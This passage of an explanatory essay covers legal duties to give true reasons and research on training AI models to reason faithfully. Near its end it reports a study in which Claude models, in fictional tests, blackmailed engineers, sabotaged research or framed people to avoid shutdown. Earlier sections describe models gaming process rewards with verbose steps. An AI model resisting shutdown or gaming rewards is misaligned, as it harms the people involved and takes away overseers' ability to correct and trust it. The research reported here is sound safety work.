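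A false reason doesn't by itself prove discrimination. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved an employer's reasons for dismissing a Black supervisor, but thought the real reason might have been a personal grudge. The Supreme Court held that the supervisor still had to prove racial discrimination. A court may treat a false reason as evidence of a hidden motive, but false reasons can also have other causes, such as a mistake. With a model, investigators can look for better evidence by changing the suspect fact and rerunning the decision, as in the loan tests described earlier.

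Judges are usually reluctant to examine government officials' motives, but they did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

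The Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could support his choice. It sent the case back anyway because the voting-rights reason seemed "contrived", and the government soon dropped the citizenship question. The decision was within the range of reasonable ones, but the stated reason wasn't the one that produced it. The ordinary *Chenery* rule would not have revealed this, because it limits a court to the agency's stated reason without requiring the court to check whether that reason produced the decision.

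### Reasons owed to the person affected

Some laws require decision-makers to give their true reasons even if the decision was correct. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. So if a bank's model rejects someone because of a missed payment, the bank can't cite low income instead, even if that income would also have justified a refusal. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

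European law goes further for decisions made entirely by machine. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, wouldn't properly explain the assessment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. One suitable method may be to say how far different data would have changed the result, similar to the tests of operative reasons described earlier. If the company claims that an explanation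 would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

The ruling applies even when one company calculates a score and another makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note, traces this to an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, under which a score can itself be an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it.

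These duties concern faithfulness more than soundness. If the model actually refused the woman the heating benefit because it misread her savings, then "you have $9,000 in savings" is false but accurately reports why she was refused. It would be a bad ground for the decision under *Chenery*, but a useful explanation under the European ruling, because she could see exactly what to correct. A letter that cited her income would have given a sound reason but hidden the error.

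### What would happen to the heating benefit

The woman would normally go to an administrative hearing before she reached a court. The hearing officer would usually look at her claim afresh, find that she earns too much, and refuse it again for the right reason. If the agency instead defended the original letter in a federal court, the result would depend on details that the letter doesn't mention:

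| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The law makes everyone above the income limit ineligible, and she agrees that she earns $2,400 | The refusal stands, because the agency had no choice |
| Officials may waive the income limit for hardship | The case goes back, because the agency has to decide about a waiver |
| She says that $2,400 includes a one-off payment | The case goes back, because the agency has to establish her normal income |
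| The letter gave both her savings and her income as reasons | The refusal probably stands, if the agency would clearly have refused for income alone |
| The only dispute is whether "earnings" in the statute includes overtime | Unsettled since *Loper Bright* |
| The real reason was her ethnic origin | Her income doesn't excuse the discrimination, but may limit what she can recover |

To predict how a court will treat a correct refusal with a false reason, a reviewer also has to know whether the agency was free to decide otherwise. If it was, "correct" means only that the law allowed the refusal, and the agency might have decided differently without the false reason.

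The false reason does harm even where the refusal stands. The woman might spend weeks collecting bank statements to prove that she has $900, and then learn that her savings were never the obstacle. If the letter had mentioned her income, she could have skipped the appeal and applied again when her working hours fell.

### Agencies that let a model write the reasons

The argument over AI in American agencies has so far mostly concerned regulations, not individual benefits. The Washington Post obtained a plan by the U.S. DOGE Service, a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, to use AI in repealing half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed about 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that worked like this would break the law in several ways.

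Ascher and Lewis's simplest argument is that language models make the kinds of mistakes courts already punish. A model can invent a fact, overlook part of a long record or agree too readily with its instructions. Agencies that rely on mathematical models must explain and defend their methods, and Ascher and Lewis think the same duty covers language models. The agency should be able to explain how it chose and prompted the model and how it checked the results.

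Ascher and Lewis, who both work for a policy group, also argue that the law requires officials themselves to consider the evidence and the public's comments, and that an official who signs whatever the model produces has not done this. A court could also find, as in the census case, that the official's reason was "contrived" to support a decision already made. They call their analysis provisional and accept that pure rubber-stamping may never happen. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need human lawyers and experts to do substantial work.

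Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose that courts look harder at an agency's use of AI in three circumstances:

- Congress left the agency many value judgments to make.
- The AI did substantive work, such as analysis or drafting, instead of finding or summarizing documents.
- The decision affects people's rights or safety.

The heating benefit shows how these factors can conflict. A fixed income limit leaves little to judgment, which favors a light review. But the model wrote the reason itself, and the decision could leave someone without heat. Orbea and Froude call their test holistic and don't say how a court should weigh conflicting factors. They also rest much of their case on the claim that current AI can't consider evidence and give reasons, and that claim is the weakest part. Even if a model reasoned very well, its argument might not be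 why the official acted, so the concern about accountability would remain.

Officials have always signed documents that someone else drafted, which is the main difficulty for critics who object to reasons written by a model. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1943 that it wasn't requiring the SEC to justify itself in any particular manner. Courts also rarely ask how an official reached a decision, unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. A challenger would therefore usually do better to show that the text is wrong than to show that a model wrote it. The savings figure in the woman's letter is false whoever drafted it, and the ordinary rules already cover that error.

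Authorship matters more when the letter looks fine. Suppose an official decides to refuse the woman for a reason he won't admit, and asks the model for the best lawful justification. The model chooses her income as the ground and writes a sound letter. Nothing in the letter would reveal the pretext, just as nothing in Ross's voting-rights explanation did. The lawyers in the census case uncovered it through emails and drafts. The equivalent evidence here would be the official's instructions to the model, which a court could examine only if the agency had kept them.

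## Correcting the reason, in one case and in training

A reviewer who finds that a model gave a false reason for a right action has to deal with that case and decide whether the model needs to change. The case usually comes first because a patient or customer is waiting.

### Four questions for a single case

Suppose the strep patient's chart says that the model chose azithromycin because streptococci resist penicillin. The reviewer can ask, in this order:

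1. Do grounds other than the model's reason settle the action?
2. Can someone still stop or reverse the action?
3. Will anyone use the reason again, including the model?
4. Does someone have a right to a true reason?

The answer to the first question should come from the chart, not from asking the model to defend its choice. The other grounds must also be enough to decide the action, not merely permit it. The prescription can stand because the recorded allergy rules out amoxicillin and azithromycin is an acceptable alternative. An income of $2,400 is enough to refuse the heating benefit only if officials can't waive the income limit.

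The answer to the second question determines how much checking is needed before the action. A doctor can stop azithromycin tomorrow, so the patient can start taking it while someone checks the reason. An agent about to delete a customer's files should wait for that check.

A false reason in a chart can do harm long after the prescription ends. Another doctor might mistake "resists penicillin" for a laboratory result and choose a stronger antibiotic than the patient needs. The model might also apply the same false rule to the next patient, so the third question can lead to tests on similar cases.

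On the fourth question, the patient needs a sound reason, but a rejected loan applicant needs the reason the bank acted on, which some credit laws require the bank to disclose. If the bank instead gives a better reason that it never used, it gives the applicant a second false account. It should either disclose the actual reason or make a new decision and explain that one.

| Situation | What to do |
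|---|---|
| Other grounds settle the action, and nobody will reuse the reason or has a right to it | Keep the action and log the error |
| Other grounds settle the action, but the reason is in a record or someone needs a true one | Keep the action and amend the reason |
| Other grounds don't settle the action, and someone can still stop or reverse it | Decide afresh |
| Other grounds don't settle the action, and it is too late to reverse it | Correct the record and repair any harm |
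| The model may use the same reason in other cases | Test sibling cases as well |

The reviewer should amend a reason by adding a signed and dated correction and leaving the original visible. If the clinic overwrites the original, it can no longer count how often the model gives false reasons. To decide the case again, a person or a new session of the model should start from the corrected facts, without seeing the old recommendation or its justification. For the woman who applied for the heating benefit, that means starting from savings of $900.

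If the model also withholds amoxicillin from strep patients who have no allergy, correcting charts one at a time won't be enough. The clinic can add a rule to its software or stop using the model for this purpose, but the false belief will stay in the model until someone retrains it.

### What an outcome reward pays for

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores the reasoning steps.

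One common method compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Suppose a model attempts the strep case 100 times and earns 1 for azithromycin and 0 for amoxicillin. The average reward in these invented results is 0.54, and the standard deviation is about 0.50:

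| Reason and prescription (invented) | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the allergy, prescribes azithromycin | 36 | 1 | +0.92 |
| "Streptococci resist penicillin", prescribes azithromycin | 18 | 1 | +0.92 |
| Notes the allergy, prescribes amoxicillin | 4 | 0 | −1.08 |
| "Amoxicillin is not a penicillin", prescribes amoxicillin | 42 | 0 | −1.08 |

Attempts that give the false claim about resistance score exactly as high as those that give the sound reason. The four attempts that noted the allergy and then made a mistake score as low as the 42 that got the drug's family wrong.

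Both problems occur in real attempts. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cut off reasoning traces at 90% of their length and had the model finish them again. Some short traces that had first led to a right answer now led to a wrong one, and a substantial fraction of the traces that had first led to a wrong answer now led to a right one.

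Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, sorted a small Qwen model's solutions by whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was right. Right answers with wrong reasoning scored about as high as fully correct solutions, and wrong answers with right reasoning scored about as low as fully wrong ones. An outcome reward produces this pattern by definition, but two process reward models, which are trained to score each step, produced it too. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models inherit the bias from training data filtered by whether the final answer was right.

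### Do outcome rewards improve reasoning anyway?

An outcome reward can still favor sound reasoning on average, because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often. In the invented results, attempts that noted the allergy were right 90% of the time and had an average advantage of +0.72. Attempts with a false reason were right 30% of the time and had an average advantage of −0.48. Training would therefore make the model note the allergy more often, even though nobody scored the reasons.

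Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to produce a right answer, and that the model makes enough attempts, with some right and some wrong.

The proof treats all incorrect reasoning as one group, which can obscure a particular false reason that earns a high reward. In the table, "streptococci resist penicillin" always earns +0.92, more than the +0.72 average for noting the allergy. Training would discourage false reasons overall but strengthen this one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a model's existing biases and factual errors when they happen to lead to right answers.

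Better training cases can help. If the developer adds strep patients with no allergy, a model that acts on the claim about resistance will prescribe the wrong drug and lose reward, much as moving the coin exposed the game-playing agent. For multiple-choice questions, *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends adding wrong options and making them more tempting. A random guess earns the reward 25% of the time with four options, but only 10% with ten. Options that are easy to rule out help little, because a model can eliminate them even with flawed reasoning.

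To test whether reasoning improves in practice, Wen and colleagues introduced a measure called CoT-Pass@K. The older measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K is the chance that at least one has both the right answer and correct reasoning. Suppose a model makes ten attempts. Four have the right answer, and two of those also have correct reasoning. If you pick three attempts at random, Pass@3 is 83% and CoT-Pass@3 is 53%.

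The difference matters because earlier work had found that an untrained model could catch up with a trained one on Pass@K if both had enough attempts. Some researchers concluded that training adds no new reasoning ability and only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues also saw the untrained model catch up on Pass@K on problems from AIME, an American school maths contest. But on CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead even when both had 1,024 attempts, because many of the untrained model's late successes were right answers with wrong reasoning. The gap was smaller on easier problems, and training brought no improvement on one set that included many physics questions.

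This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning, but the improvement was incomplete. By the end of training, the model answered many training questions correctly on nearly every attempt. For the median question among these, only about 70% of the right answers had correct reasoning. An outcome reward can't correct the reasoning in the other 30%, because when every attempt at a question earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. A small model judged the reasoning, and since such judges often miss flaws behind right answers, the true share may be below 70%.

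Other measurements of the remaining flaws give conflicting results. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20% to 40% of right answers from several models had flawed reasoning, and that the share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) found flaws in 26% of a base model's right answers, but in only 8% after ordinary training with an outcome reward. They argue against relying on outcome rewards, but these figures suggest that such a reward removed most of the flaws. The comparison is rough because the two percentages may come from different problems.

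### Reasoning that makes no difference

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested something different. They asked whether the answer depended on the reasoning and whether the reasoning was clear enough to lead a reader to the answer. They used two measures:

- Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the trace off at each point, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how far the probability of its original answer changes. A score near 0 means that the model had effectively settled on the answer before it began to reason.
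- Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) removes the answer from the trace and gives the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if that model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

They trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle with an outcome reward. CIR fell on 19 and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, which suggests the written reasoning contributed little.

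These results don't contradict those of Wen and colleagues. CoT-Pass@K measures whether reasoning is correct, while CIR measures whether it affects the answer. Neither CIR nor SR measures whether the reasoning is true. The false reasoning "Streptococci resist penicillin, so avoid penicillins" could score well on both, because the model's choice may depend on it and a reader can infer the choice from it. Wen and colleagues also trained a model about ten times larger, and they used contest maths, where it's harder to reach the answer without working it out.

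*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) supports the more pessimistic view for questions that combine images and text. Training with an outcome reward raised accuracy, but the share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning consistent with it didn't change, because more responses had reasoning that didn't support the answer. In arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that outcome rewards changed what a model wrote but not how it represented reasoning errors internally.

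Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight puzzles where CIR and SR were both near zero, they first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, without the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of under 0.1. With enough examples, final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The other remedy, adding CIR or SR to the reward, needed no examples and improved both scores without lowering accuracy, but it didn't reliably help with puzzles the model could almost never solve.

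### Rewarding the steps

An alternative is to reward the reasoning directly. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on school maths problems and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
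| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

The process reward gave the highest accuracy and the fewest valid traces. According to the study's abstract, this reward made the steps more valid, but the results show the opposite. The model wrote long chains that sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. The mixed reward did much better on validity. But the validity scores cover only 45 questions, and the researchers trained each version once, so another run could change the order.

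Ye and colleagues found a clearer failure when they added a process reward model's scores to the outcome reward. The model learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that raised its average score, and its accuracy fell below what training on the outcome reward alone achieved. Rewarding a model for reasons that look good may therefore teach it to make them look better without improving its reasoning.

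The paper's own method, PROF, uses the step scores to select training attempts instead of adding them to the reward. The model makes more attempts than training needs, and the process reward model ranks the ones with right answers. Training keeps the best-ranked of these, along with a balanced number of wrong attempts so that the model still learns what to avoid.

The filter is fairly imprecise. When it discarded the lower half of the right answers, it removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. If 26 of 100 right answers have flawed reasoning, it discards about 17 of them along with 33 sound ones. Of the 50 that remain, about 9 have flawed reasoning, so the flawed share falls from 26% to 18%.

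The gains were modest on a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose from 49.9% with the outcome reward to 51.7% with PROF, and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 8% to 6%. PROF needs extra computation to generate and score the attempts it discards, but it still did better when ordinary training used the same amount of computation.

Wang and colleagues' method rewards steps that leave the model's likely answer stable after small random changes to its internal activity. On a model of similar size, it averaged 71.8%, compared with 69.6% for outcome training, and needed about 1.2 times the computation. Stability is an uncertain sign of sound reasoning, though, because a model that firmly believed streptococci resist penicillin could give a very stable answer.

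*Prioritizing the Best* ranks the reasoning behind right answers to the same question and gives higher rewards to better reasoning. After this training, 54.7% of responses had both a right answer and consistent reasoning, compared with 47.4% after outcome training.

Process rewards are safer when a program can check each step. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated maths problems from diagrams of their correct steps, so they could verify solutions exactly. Adding this check to the outcome reward improved first-attempt success by 4% to 5% on problems longer than those in training. They counted a solution as a success only if both its steps and its answer were right.

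They also tried a strict reward, which rewards a right answer only if every step is correct. In the strep example, that would change the advantage of "streptococci resist penicillin" from +0.92 to −0.75. But attempts that noted the allergy and then made an error would still get no reward. A strict reward may also slow early training. *FAPO* describes right answers with flawed reasoning as stepping stones that help a model reach correct answers before it can produce fully correct solutions.

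*VeriLogic* (2026) scores the verdict and its proof separately, much as a reviewer can score an action and its reason. A model that correctly judges a statement true but gives a proof that fails gets credit for the verdict but not the proof. The checker doesn't verify every sentence of the model's reasoning, and the reasons for a prescription would be harder to check.

### Training on good reasons

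Developers can also train a model to imitate examples of good conduct that include the reasons for it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios. In these tests, an agent could pursue its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs.

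The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and kept only the responses in which the model behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced misconduct to 15%. They then generated new responses with an instruction about values added to the prompt, and removed the instruction before training. These responses also showed only good behavior, but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

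Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on examples of good behavior works better when the examples explain it well. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. The most successful instruction was to oppose deception, work transparently and leave final decisions to humans, so it may have changed the values and tone of the responses as well as the amount of reasoning. It was also the best of several that the researchers tried, so a repeat might give a somewhat worse result than the 3%. The ordinary examples also included some reasons. In one, an agent refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity.

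The number of examples doesn't seem to explain the result, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set. A cleaner test would use the same responses twice, once in full and once with the explanations deleted.

The explanations in this study were the ones the model gave the user. Hidden reasoning was switched off, and the study didn't test whether the explanations caused each action. The results show that training on explained behavior changed what the model did, but not that its later explanations were faithful.

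Another experiment is better evidence that the lesson carried over to new situations. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. The model had no action to take in these examples, yet misconduct in the agent tests fell about as far as it had with the largest set of agent examples, which contained 28 times as much text. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct was 19%. The rewriting clearly mattered, although it could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

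They also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories that explained why their AI characters acted as they did. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories were necessary, and suggest that any stories about kind, ethical AI might work.

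To correct the false belief about streptococci, a developer could similarly train the model on prescriptions, with explanations, for patients with and without the allergy. The developer should keep the sibling cases used to find the fault out of the training data. Otherwise, the model could do well on them only because it had learned those cases.

A developer can also train a model's explanations instead of its decisions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes a model trained to explain how hints affected its answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers then taught it new behavior on nonsense questions, without updating the example explanations. Its explanations matched its new behavior better than its original behavior. This training wouldn't correct a model's belief that streptococci resist penicillin, but it could make the model more likely to report when that belief determined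 a prescription.
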